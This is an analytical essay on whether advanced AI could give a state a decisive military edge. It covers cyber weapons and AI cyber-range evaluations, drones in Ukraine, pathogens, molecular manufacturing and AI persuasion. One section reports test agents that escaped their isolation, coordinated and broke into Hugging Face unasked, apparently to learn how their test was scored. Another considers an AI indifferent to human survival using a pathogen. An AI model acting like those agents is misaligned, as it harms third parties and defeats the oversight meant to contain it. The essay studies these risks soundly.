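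The result will therefore depend on the opponent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to AGI, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it will gradually fall behind and perhaps collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, without anyone destroying its weapons. The essay describes the smaller nuclear powers as easier to disarm. Lieber and Press likewise expect technology to widen the gap between the strongest and weakest nuclear states.

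North Korea, which has perhaps ten or more missiles that can reach the United States, is the most plausible target for a disarming strike. If a strike had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten such missiles, and defenses had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one that survived, there would be about a 95 percent chance that none got through. But North Korea also has many shorter-range missiles that can reach Seoul and Tokyo, and interceptors that depend on a missile's long climb into space would be of little use against them.

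## Cyber weapons as a route into every domain

An attacker would not have to find a rival's submarines or shoot down its missiles if it could shut down the computers they depend on. The argument that AI could do this to a rival's whole military has four premises:

1. Forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space depend on software.
2. That software has flaws that would let an outsider shut it down or take control of it.
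3. A sufficiently advanced AI would find the flaws before the defenders did.
4. An attacker who exploited enough of them at the same time would leave the opponent unable to fight.

If all four are true, cyber weapons have breadth, because an attack in cyberspace would also stop tanks, ships, aircraft and satellites.

Armed forces depend on software, and software has flaws. An F-35 fighter has more than eight million lines of code, and its mechanics use a separate computer system to order parts. But some forces depend on software much less than others. Artillery crews can aim with printed tables, and the driver of a diesel truck can navigate with a paper map. An attacker also has to reach a computer to exploit its flaws.

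### The splendid first cyber strike

Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would also leave the victim unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. This would be difficult because a cyber force consists of people, their tools, and the access they have already gained to enemy networks, whereas the targets of a nuclear first strike are missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and fairly few. The tools fit on a memory stick, and the people can work from rented servers in a neutral country. The victim's operators may also have planted software in the attacker's power grid years earlier and set it to activate unless someone regularly cancels it.

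The attacker might find it easier to repair its own networks first, so that the victim's hackers could not break in. The AI that finds flaws in the victim's networks could also find them in the attacker's. But private companies own most power grids, banks and telephone networks, so the government would have to get thousands of companies to install the patches. If both countries use the same software, the victim can install the patches too, and the attacker loses the flaws it was planning to exploit.

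Even if the strike worked, the victim could respond with ordinary weapons, as Israel did in 2019 when it bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers.

### Sabotage at an isolated plant

Armed forces keep many of their most important computers off the internet, a practice security engineers call air-gapping. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even an AGI would have no reliable way to reach these computers, and concludes that fighting better in cyberspace falls far short of leaving an enemy defenseless.

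Stuxnet got around an air gap at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the software in on a USB stick. Stuxnet then made the centrifuges, which enrich uranium, spin at speeds that broke them. According to the Cato Institute, it destroyed as much as 10 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity.

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) estimates that this delayed the Iranian program by less than three months. Slayton thinks intelligence was the attackers' greatest expense. They had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges, and engineers tend to share such details with each other without storing them on a computer. Getting them usually takes human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks.

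A superpower can afford many operations like Stuxnet, even if each one costs more than the defense. But a decisive attack would need one for every important type of enemy equipment, all ready on the same day.

AI would make this cheaper, because skilled labor accounted for most of the costs on both sides, according to Slayton. AI could replace many of the hackers and perhaps some of the nuclear engineers, but it would help less with getting a person with a USB stick into a guarded building.

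The attackers could not use Stuxnet again after security researchers discovered it in June 2010. By the end of that year, Microsoft had fixed all four of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet exploited.

### Russia's attacks on Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test so far of what cyberattacks add to a major war. Gavin Wilde writes in a paper for Carnegie that Russia had attacked Ukrainian networks for nearly a decade to wear down the country's will, and turned to brute force in 2022 after this failed. These are some of the most serious attacks:

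| Date | Target | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three regional power companies | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until crews operated the equipment by hand |
| February 2022 | Viasat satellite internet | Tens of thousands of modems failed in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and many needed replacing |
| April 2022 | A power company | Nothing lasting, because defenders stopped an attack that could have cut off about two million people |
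| October 2022 | An electrical substation | A local blackout during a wave of missile strikes |
| December 2023 | Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator | About 24 million subscribers lost service, many of them for days |

The Viasat attack came closest to what believers in cyber weapons imagine. It began about an hour before the invasion and hit a network that the Ukrainian military used. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first called it a huge loss of communications but later explained that the military had used the satellites only as a backup. Ukraine was also receiving Starlink terminals within days.

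Missiles did far more damage to Ukraine's power grid than hackers did. Russia began striking the grid with missiles and drones in October 2022, and by mid-November Ukraine's prime minister said almost half of the energy system was out of action. Engineers can often restart a hacked substation the same day, but may need months to replace a destroyed transformer.

This evidence has limits. Russia expected a short war and may have wanted to keep some Ukrainian networks intact for its own use. Ukraine had years of practice at repairing the damage, and foreign technology companies helped it. A less prepared country might have done worse.

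*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), published by RAND, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects: attackers struggle to predict what an attack will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to expand the strategic potential of cyberattacks, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

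If he is right, future attackers will be able to do much more, but they may not be much better at predicting the results. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukrainian companies. It spread around the world, did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate, and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

Healey (2025), in *Is Cyber Revolutionary or Barely Relevant in Modern Warfare?*, agrees that cyberattacks are still far from revolutionizing warfare, but warns against assuming that they always will be, since the digital age is only a few decades old. This is a good reason not to rely on evidence from Ukraine alone, especially because human hackers did nearly all of the work there.

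### What AI systems have done

The best public measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which often tests AI models before their release. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

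No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

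These networks were small and weakly defended, and the models started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the tests did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

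GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with nearly 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its reliability is still somewhat uncertain, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and because all 12 attempts were on the same network.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several features that made the test easier than a real attack. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards against harmful requests were off, although a government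 that controlled the model could turn them off too.

However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defense, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

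OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's main evidence was that Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. This falls far short of showing that the model could attack a missile cruiser or an air defense network.

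*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
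| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but the two may have tested different targets, and human experts led OpenAI's assessment. Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly any better at evading detection. The evasion result matters most for war, because an attacker who wants to disable many systems at once has to stay hidden until the attack begins.

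### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone asking them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

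According to OpenAI's incident report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Astra was not involved. In a test OpenAI later designed to elicit similar behavior, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

The intrusion is evidence that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate an attack on a real organization. It also shows that isolation can fail even when the people responsible for it believe it works. But a government would have trouble using a weapon that behaved this way, because the agents could start a war by attacking the wrong target during a crisis or reveal the plan by attacking the right target too early.

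### Breaking in everywhere at once

A test ends when the model takes over one network, but a decisive attack would have to disable many networks at almost the same time, before the victim could disconnect the rest.

One approach is to break into military networks early and wait. A single discovery could ruin the plan, because defenders would then know what to look for in the other networks. Suppose an attacker has hidden software in 20 networks 30 days before an invasion. If each network's defenders have a 1 percent chance per day of discovering it, the chance that it stays hidden in all 20 until the invasion is about 0.2 percent. If the daily chance is 0.1 percent, the chance of staying hidden rises to about 55 percent.

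Intruders sometimes remain hidden for much longer than a month. In 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. But the agencies found the intrusion, and an attacker that has lost some of its access has to consider that its rival may be secretly monitoring the rest.

The attacker could instead break into all its targets on the last night before the war. AI makes this more plausible because an attacker can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and half of its runs took more than 15 hours. If 20 attacks on similar networks began together, the defenders of the first network to fall could raise the alarm hours before the attacker had taken over most of the others. Faster models would shorten this warning time.

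Attacks on military systems are also harder to test. Irregular could test Astra on a browser or a phone because anyone can get one. An attacker usually cannot buy a copy of an enemy's air defense radar, so it has to steal the software or practice on a replica based on guesswork. More intelligence would improve the guesses, but an unexpected setting on the real radar could still make the attack fail.

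### Working without the computers

Organizations can often keep doing their most important work while their computers are down. In November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's welfare ministry, and the prime minister said the attackers had used AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the ministry took its online services down as a precaution but kept paying pensions and benefits. An attack on the European Commission that month lasted ten days and disrupted its personnel system, but staff still got paid, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*.

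These attacks were probably much less capable than those a state could carry out with the best models. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said they exploited known weaknesses. AI had made them faster, more persistent and cheaper.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, Huntley and Shives quote the strategist Colin Gray, who compared cyberattacks to the bombing of Britain in the Second World War. He thought a country should prepare to accept some damage and fight on. "Cyber offense will register some success, but so what," he wrote. This is too dismissive if an invasion follows within hours, because an air defense crew that needs a day to restart its radar may be attacked before it finishes. Gray's advice works best for countries that have time to recover.

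### Who gains from better AI

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. OpenAI and Irregular said they were reporting the previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automatic repair systems found 86 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 68 percent. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how the British government has also begun testing AI models in its own cyber defense, because simulations give only a limited picture of how the models perform in practice.

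The think tank CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, partly by letting them respond in real time. It warned that this might not last, partly because the most capable AI may become so expensive to run that it favors rich attackers, who can spend heavily on a few valuable targets. The Zero Energy results so far suggest the opposite, since the newer model cost less than half as much per success. CNAS's full report, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), stresses that governments can still influence which side benefits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars tend to think offense has the advantage in cyberspace but have reached no consensus.

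The outcome depends heavily on how quickly defenders can install fixes after finding a flaw. Huntley and Shives note that repairing networks probably costs more than exploiting their flaws, and that many users install fixes late.

If both sides discover the same flaws at the same time, the average number open to attack is the number they discover each month multiplied by the months a repair takes. In this invented example, AI first uncovers a large backlog of old flaws. Once the backlog is gone, the only flaws left to find are the few that programmers add.

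| Flaws discovered per month | Open flaws if repairs take six months | Open flaws if repairs take three days |
|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI: 100 | 600 | 10 |
| While AI uncovers the backlog: 1,000 | 6,000 | 100 |
| After the backlog is gone: 5 | 30 | 0.5 |

Attackers gain during the transition because AI discovers flaws faster than people can fix them. Even at the worst point of the transition, a defender that cuts its repair time to three days is safer than a slow defender was before AI. Haigh advises organizations to fix flaws within hours. This is harder for armed forces, which may have to test a change to a weapon for months before trusting it and cannot easily update a submarine on patrol.

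Defenders probably gain in the long run, because they control the systems they defend and can redesign them. Huntley and Shives give the example of computers that store data and instructions in physically separate memory, which would make some kinds of attack impossible. AI could make such redesigns much cheaper by rewriting old software. But if AI also leads people to write far more software without checking it well, new flaws could keep appearing fast enough to prolong the transition.

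The state with the best AI gains most in the meantime, whether it attacks or defends, because it can repair its own systems while its rivals' are still exposed. How long this lasts depends on how soon others catch up. AISI found that in 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that downloadable models might take longer to match the most recent advances. A military that needs a year to update its weapons could still be exposed after its country's AI has caught up.

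### Scores

| | Breadth | Offensive effect | Decisiveness | Usability | Durability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons run by people | Partly | Yes for disruption, less for physical damage | No | Yes, but attacks can spread | Until discovery and repair | No |
| AI cyber weapons with a large lead, during the transition | Yes, against forces without manual fallback | Yes, if repairs are slow | Only with other forces, and not against a secure nuclear arsenal | Yes, if the holder can control the agents | Probably months | Doubtful |
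| AI cyber weapons after rivals catch up and repair their systems | Partly | Probably not | No | Yes | Short | No |

A state would probably get the most from AI cyber weapons by combining them with a conventional attack. If a cyberattack shut down a rival's air defenses for six hours, aircraft already near the border could destroy radars and runways, and that damage would remain after the software was restored. An army that needed a month to arrive would gain much less from the outage.

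## Drone swarms, pathogens, molecular manufacturing and persuasion

Engineers can usually restore software after a cyberattack, so an attacker who wants lasting results also needs another weapon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid AI research might bring. Other writers add persuasion, which would let an attacker win without destroying anything. The evidence for these four is very uneven. Drones already cause most of the casualties in a major war, while nobody is known to have built the machines the proposed nanotechnology requires.

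### Drones in Ukraine

People who expect drone swarms to win wars usually argue that if a drone costs much less than whatever stops it, the attacker can keep sending drones until the defender runs out of interceptors. Drones in a true swarm also coordinate with each other, but in Ukraine one pilot usually steers one drone by video. The war there is therefore better evidence about cheap, numerous drones than about coordinated ones.

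Drones caused about 70 percent of Russia's losses in September 2026, or 32,739 of the 46,230 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, according to Ukrainian figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). An analyst quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026) put the share at 70 to 80 percent in May. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reports a figure of 95 percent from former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but that is the share of strikes, not casualties. Ukrainian units earn points toward new equipment for each drone kill they record on video, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, and no independent party can check the totals.

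The killing has barely moved the front. Russia took hundreds of square kilometers a month in 2024 and 2025, but has averaged about 10.5 a month since May 2026, according to an AFP calculation in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. It lost ground in September and October, according to *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). In November, Russian troops moved into 232 square kilometers and Ukrainian troops cleared 214, according to Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). By Ukraine's count, Russia lost 68,104 soldiers that month, or about 3,400 for every square kilometer of net gain.

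Drones seem to help defenders, because attackers have to move in the open. Any vehicle moving within about 20 kilometers of the front is likely to get hit, so Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults by September. It tried more armored assaults in November, hoping that autumn weather would hide them, but gained little.

But drones can't be the whole explanation, since both armies already used them heavily while Russia was still advancing. Russia has since lost access to Starlink. It has also had trouble replacing its casualties. A NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) said Russia had lost about 455,000 soldiers in 2026 and recruited about 415,000.

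### Interception, jamming and nets

Russia also sends drones deep into Ukraine. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies hundreds of kilometers and explodes on its target. The table shows how many Russian weapons of several types Ukraine says it stopped. The figures come from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026), and two reports by the Ukrainian news site UA.News, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

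| Russian weapon | Period in 2026 | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet and Molniya drones near the front | 29 October to 4 November | 91% |
| Propeller-driven Shaheds | October | 89% |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | October | 66% |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 22 to 28 November | 77% |
| Other Shaheds and decoys | 22 to 28 November | 91% |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September to November | 8% |

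After Ukraine learned to stop the slow Shaheds, Russia switched to faster, jet-powered ones. In the last week of the table, jets made up nearly 60 percent of the long-range drones Russia launched, and 255 of them got past the defenses, compared with about 70 of all the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Ukraine then got better at stopping jets too, although a single week is a short period to judge by. This kind of advantage seems to last months rather than years.

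Interception also raises the cost of each drone that gets through. A basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May and a Lancet may cost up to $68,000, according to estimates in Libertad Digital. If Ukraine stops 91 percent of both, Russia has to launch about 11 drones for each one that gets through. That comes to about $16,500 for Molniyas, which is still a good price for destroying a truck, but up to about $750,000 for Lancets.

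The defender's costs have fallen as well. If it takes two $3,000 interceptor drones to stop a $35,000 Shahed, the cost-exchange ratio is 0.17, which favors the defender. If Ukraine had to use million-dollar missiles instead, the ratio would favor Russia.

Near the front, both armies jam the radio links that drone pilots use. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Both sides responded with drones controlled through a thin optical fiber, which can't be jammed, and with nets over their supply roads, which stop both kinds of drone.

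*AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that AI pilots will make jamming useless and leave defenders with the more expensive job of shooting every drone down. Fiber-optic drones are a partial test of this prediction because they are also immune to jamming, and they did not restore movement to the front. AI-piloted drones would fly farther than a spool of fiber allows, and one person could launch hundreds of them. But defenders could use the same software in their interceptors.

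Drones have done more for the attacker at sea. Ukraine has almost no large warships, yet its explosive drone boats and missiles drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. When drones have to fly a long way, the defender has more time to stop them. Iran launched more than a thousand drones at Israel during their 12-day war in June 2025. The flight took hours, and Israel said it stopped nearly all of them, many along the way.

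Whether drones favor the attacker therefore depends on the place. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could help Taiwan resist a Chinese invasion by raising the invader's losses and disrupting its supplies. This would work only if Taiwan could buy drones cheaply, keep producing them during a war, and overcome China's countermeasures. Armies also have to reorganize before they can use drones well. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine at first had no formal specialty for drone operators but now has a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems.

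### Swarms against nuclear forces

Aschenbrenner's claim that mouse-sized drones could sabotage a rival's nuclear forces is much stronger. His swarms would contain millions or billions of them.

Ukraine came closest to trying this on 1 June 2025. After 18 months of preparation, it hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them near Russian air bases, and flew them at parked bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear force, so cheap drones have already damaged the forces of a nuclear power. But bombers in the open are the easiest nuclear target, and the operation did not damage Russia's silos or submarines. One of the trucks also caught fire before it could launch its drones.

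Mouse-sized drones would have trouble reaching many missile silos without trucks to carry them. Many silos are hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border. The Black Hornet, a 33-gram helicopter drone that several armies use for scouting, flies for about 25 minutes and can operate about two kilometers from its pilot.

The drones could recharge along the way. Suppose a 30-gram drone needs 5 watts to fly and has solar cells that supply 0.2 watts, averaged over day and night. It could then fly for about an hour a day. At 20 kilometers per hour, it would take 15 days to reach a silo 300 kilometers away, and it would have to land unnoticed two or three times a day. This is physically possible, but bad weather would stop many of the drones, and navigating for two weeks would also use power.

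Drones' small size makes them hard to detect by radar. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects. If a drone reflects a ten-thousandth as much as a light aircraft, a radar that can detect the aircraft 100 kilometers away would detect the drone only within 10 kilometers, and might misclassify it as a bird.

However, the attacker has to hide all of the drones, and a larger, more powerful swarm is harder to hide. If each drone has a one-in-a-million chance of being found before the attack, the victim has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in a swarm of a million. In a swarm of a billion, the victim would find about a thousand.

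The drones would also do little damage to a silo. An American silo door weighs about 100 tonnes, and a drone carrying ten grams of explosive won't get through it. Small drones could attack exposed equipment such as antennas and power lines, but the military could protect much of this with wire mesh. The drones couldn't reach missile submarines at sea.

Choussat (2026) points out that a drone needs much less skill to kill an unprotected person than to destroy an armored vehicle. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes a scenario in which bumblebee-sized drones assassinate a country's leaders just before a larger strike. It calculates that a standard shipping container could hold more than 20 million of these drones.

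Bumblebees show that a machine of this size can fly and navigate. But they refuel on nectar, whose sugar holds more than ten times as much energy per gram as a lithium battery. When Harvard's insect-sized RoboBee first flew without a power cable, in 2019, it stayed up for less than a second, under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight. AI might improve on this enormously, but even then, killing the leaders of a nuclear power would not reliably prevent retaliation, because they may have left orders for it.

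The swarm therefore depends on other weapons to deal with silos and submarines, but it could still matter a lot in smaller wars. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with much better AI could win one proxy war after another, even with every nuclear arsenal intact, because its rivals would not risk their own cities over someone else's territory.

### Pathogens

A contagious disease spreads by itself, so an attacker would not have to reach every base and city with missiles. Soldiers, sailors, pilots and satellite operators can all catch it, so a pathogen could affect more domains of war than most weapons. To gain a decisive advantage this way, the attacker would have to make its own people immune and leave everyone else exposed.

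Most states could not use a contagious pathogen as a weapon because they could not keep it out of their own country. COVID-19 spread to nearly every country within a few months, despite closed borders. Suppose an attacking country of 300 million people vaccinated everyone in advance with a vaccine that protected 95 percent of them. The other 15 million would still be vulnerable. If they all caught a disease that killed half of those infected, the attacker would lose 7.5 million of its own people. The pathogen could also mutate until the vaccine no longer worked, and nobody could test any of this beforehand without risking an epidemic.

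The vaccination campaign would be hard to explain to the rest of the world, and afterward everyone would know whom to blame. A nuclear-armed victim could then retaliate. Infected people take days to fall ill, so its leaders would have time to give the order, and the crew of a submarine already on patrol would probably be healthy.

A non-contagious disease would be easier to control, but the attacker would have to deliver it to every target, as with any other weapon. Goldstein and Salib mention "genetically targeted bioweapons" that a country with AGI might try to develop. These seem a doubtful solution for a state, since most large countries contain people of many ancestries and have allies with many more.

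The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons, which served the same purpose more predictably. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built a huge program, so some governments do find them useful. But using one on the scale needed to defeat a superpower would be close to suicidal.

A suicidal threat may be more useful for defense than for attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* and *AI and Cheap Weapons* both suggest that a desperate government might keep an uncontrollable pathogen as a last deterrent, to release if its country were conquered. This would make weak countries more dangerous to attack.

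None of this would restrain a group that wanted most people to die. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes the failure to a lack of expertise, not money, and warns that AI could supply it. Such a group might kill a great many people but would gain no military advantage in any ordinary sense.

An AI system indifferent to human survival might gain a decisive advantage from a pathogen, because it cannot catch a disease. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one commenter argues that an AI could accept losing 99 percent of its own side, since the surviving copies could rebuild. But today's AI systems need people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. Until machines can do all of that work, an epidemic that killed most people would probably shut down the AI too,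 so a pathogen would not be a usable weapon for it.

Defenders could also use AI, for example to detect outbreaks early and design vaccines. AI would speed up vaccine design more than trials or manufacturing, and might not speed up official procedures at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the key US meeting on approving the first COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

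### Molecular manufacturing

In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build things with atomic precision. A tiny arm would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object until the two bonded, then fetch the next molecule. Factories full of such arms would make small parts and assemble them into larger ones. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that a desktop factory could make about its own weight in products every hour. Since those products could include more factories, production could grow very quickly.

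Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, examined the military consequences of molecular manufacturing in a 1997 conference paper. He thought a country with this technology could secretly design an arsenal and mass-produce it within days, so its rivals could never be sure what they would face. New weapons might make nuclear forces vulnerable, warning times might shrink, and tiny devices for spying and sabotage might make it hard to tell when a war had begun. Countries that could make everything at home would also lose less if trade stopped.

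Gubrud mostly feared instability. If a small head start could become a large lead in weapons, each side would have a reason to begin production early and perhaps to attack early. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who wrote with Gubrud and later published a book on military nanotechnology, concentrated on uses that seemed likely to arrive sooner, such as very small armed robots. He recommended that governments ban the most dangerous ones before anyone deployed them.

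The best-known critic of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he pointed out that one machine placing a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to make a few grams to tens of grams of material. Drexler answered that the machines could copy themselves. Sixty doublings would turn one machine into about a billion billion, which together could make the same amount in less than a second.

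Smalley therefore objected to the arms themselves. A chemical reaction involves many atoms within about a billionth of a meter, and controlling each of them would take many arms. Because the arms are made of atoms too, they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that atoms would bond to the arm and would not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines in living cells, guide reactions without such fingers. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would bring molecules together mechanically, without water or enzymes. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would rarely produce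 the intended reaction.

Drexler had the stronger argument about molecular "fingers", since cells build complicated molecules one piece at a time. But he did not show that a factory working without water could make a wide range of products quickly and with few errors. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and called for experiments.

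Researchers have since demonstrated some of the individual steps:

- In 1989, IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name.
- In 2003, a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone.
- In 2006, Paul Rothemund folded strands of DNA into chosen shapes about 100 billionths of a meter across.
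- In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule that joined three amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours for each, while a ribosome can add more than ten per second.

None of these machines can make a copy of itself or anything close to a weapon. AI has already made it much easier to design new proteins, which Drexler considered a possible starting point for molecular manufacturing, and it could simulate millions of designs for molecular arms. But someone would still have to build and test them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

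A working molecular factory would not necessarily favor the attacker, since it would make defensive weapons cheaper too. Its first owner might still outproduce everyone else, unless rivals stopped it with their existing nuclear weapons. Drexler also warned early on that machines might copy themselves out of control in the wild. As weapons, such machines would have the same drawback as pathogens, and he later argued that molecular factories did not need them.

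### Persuasion

An AI that could talk a rival's leaders into surrendering would make all these weapons unnecessary. The strongest evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from Oxford and AISI, first posted in June 2026 and since revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

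Three of the experiments were about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI moved it.

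| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but none of them did better than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

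The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true.

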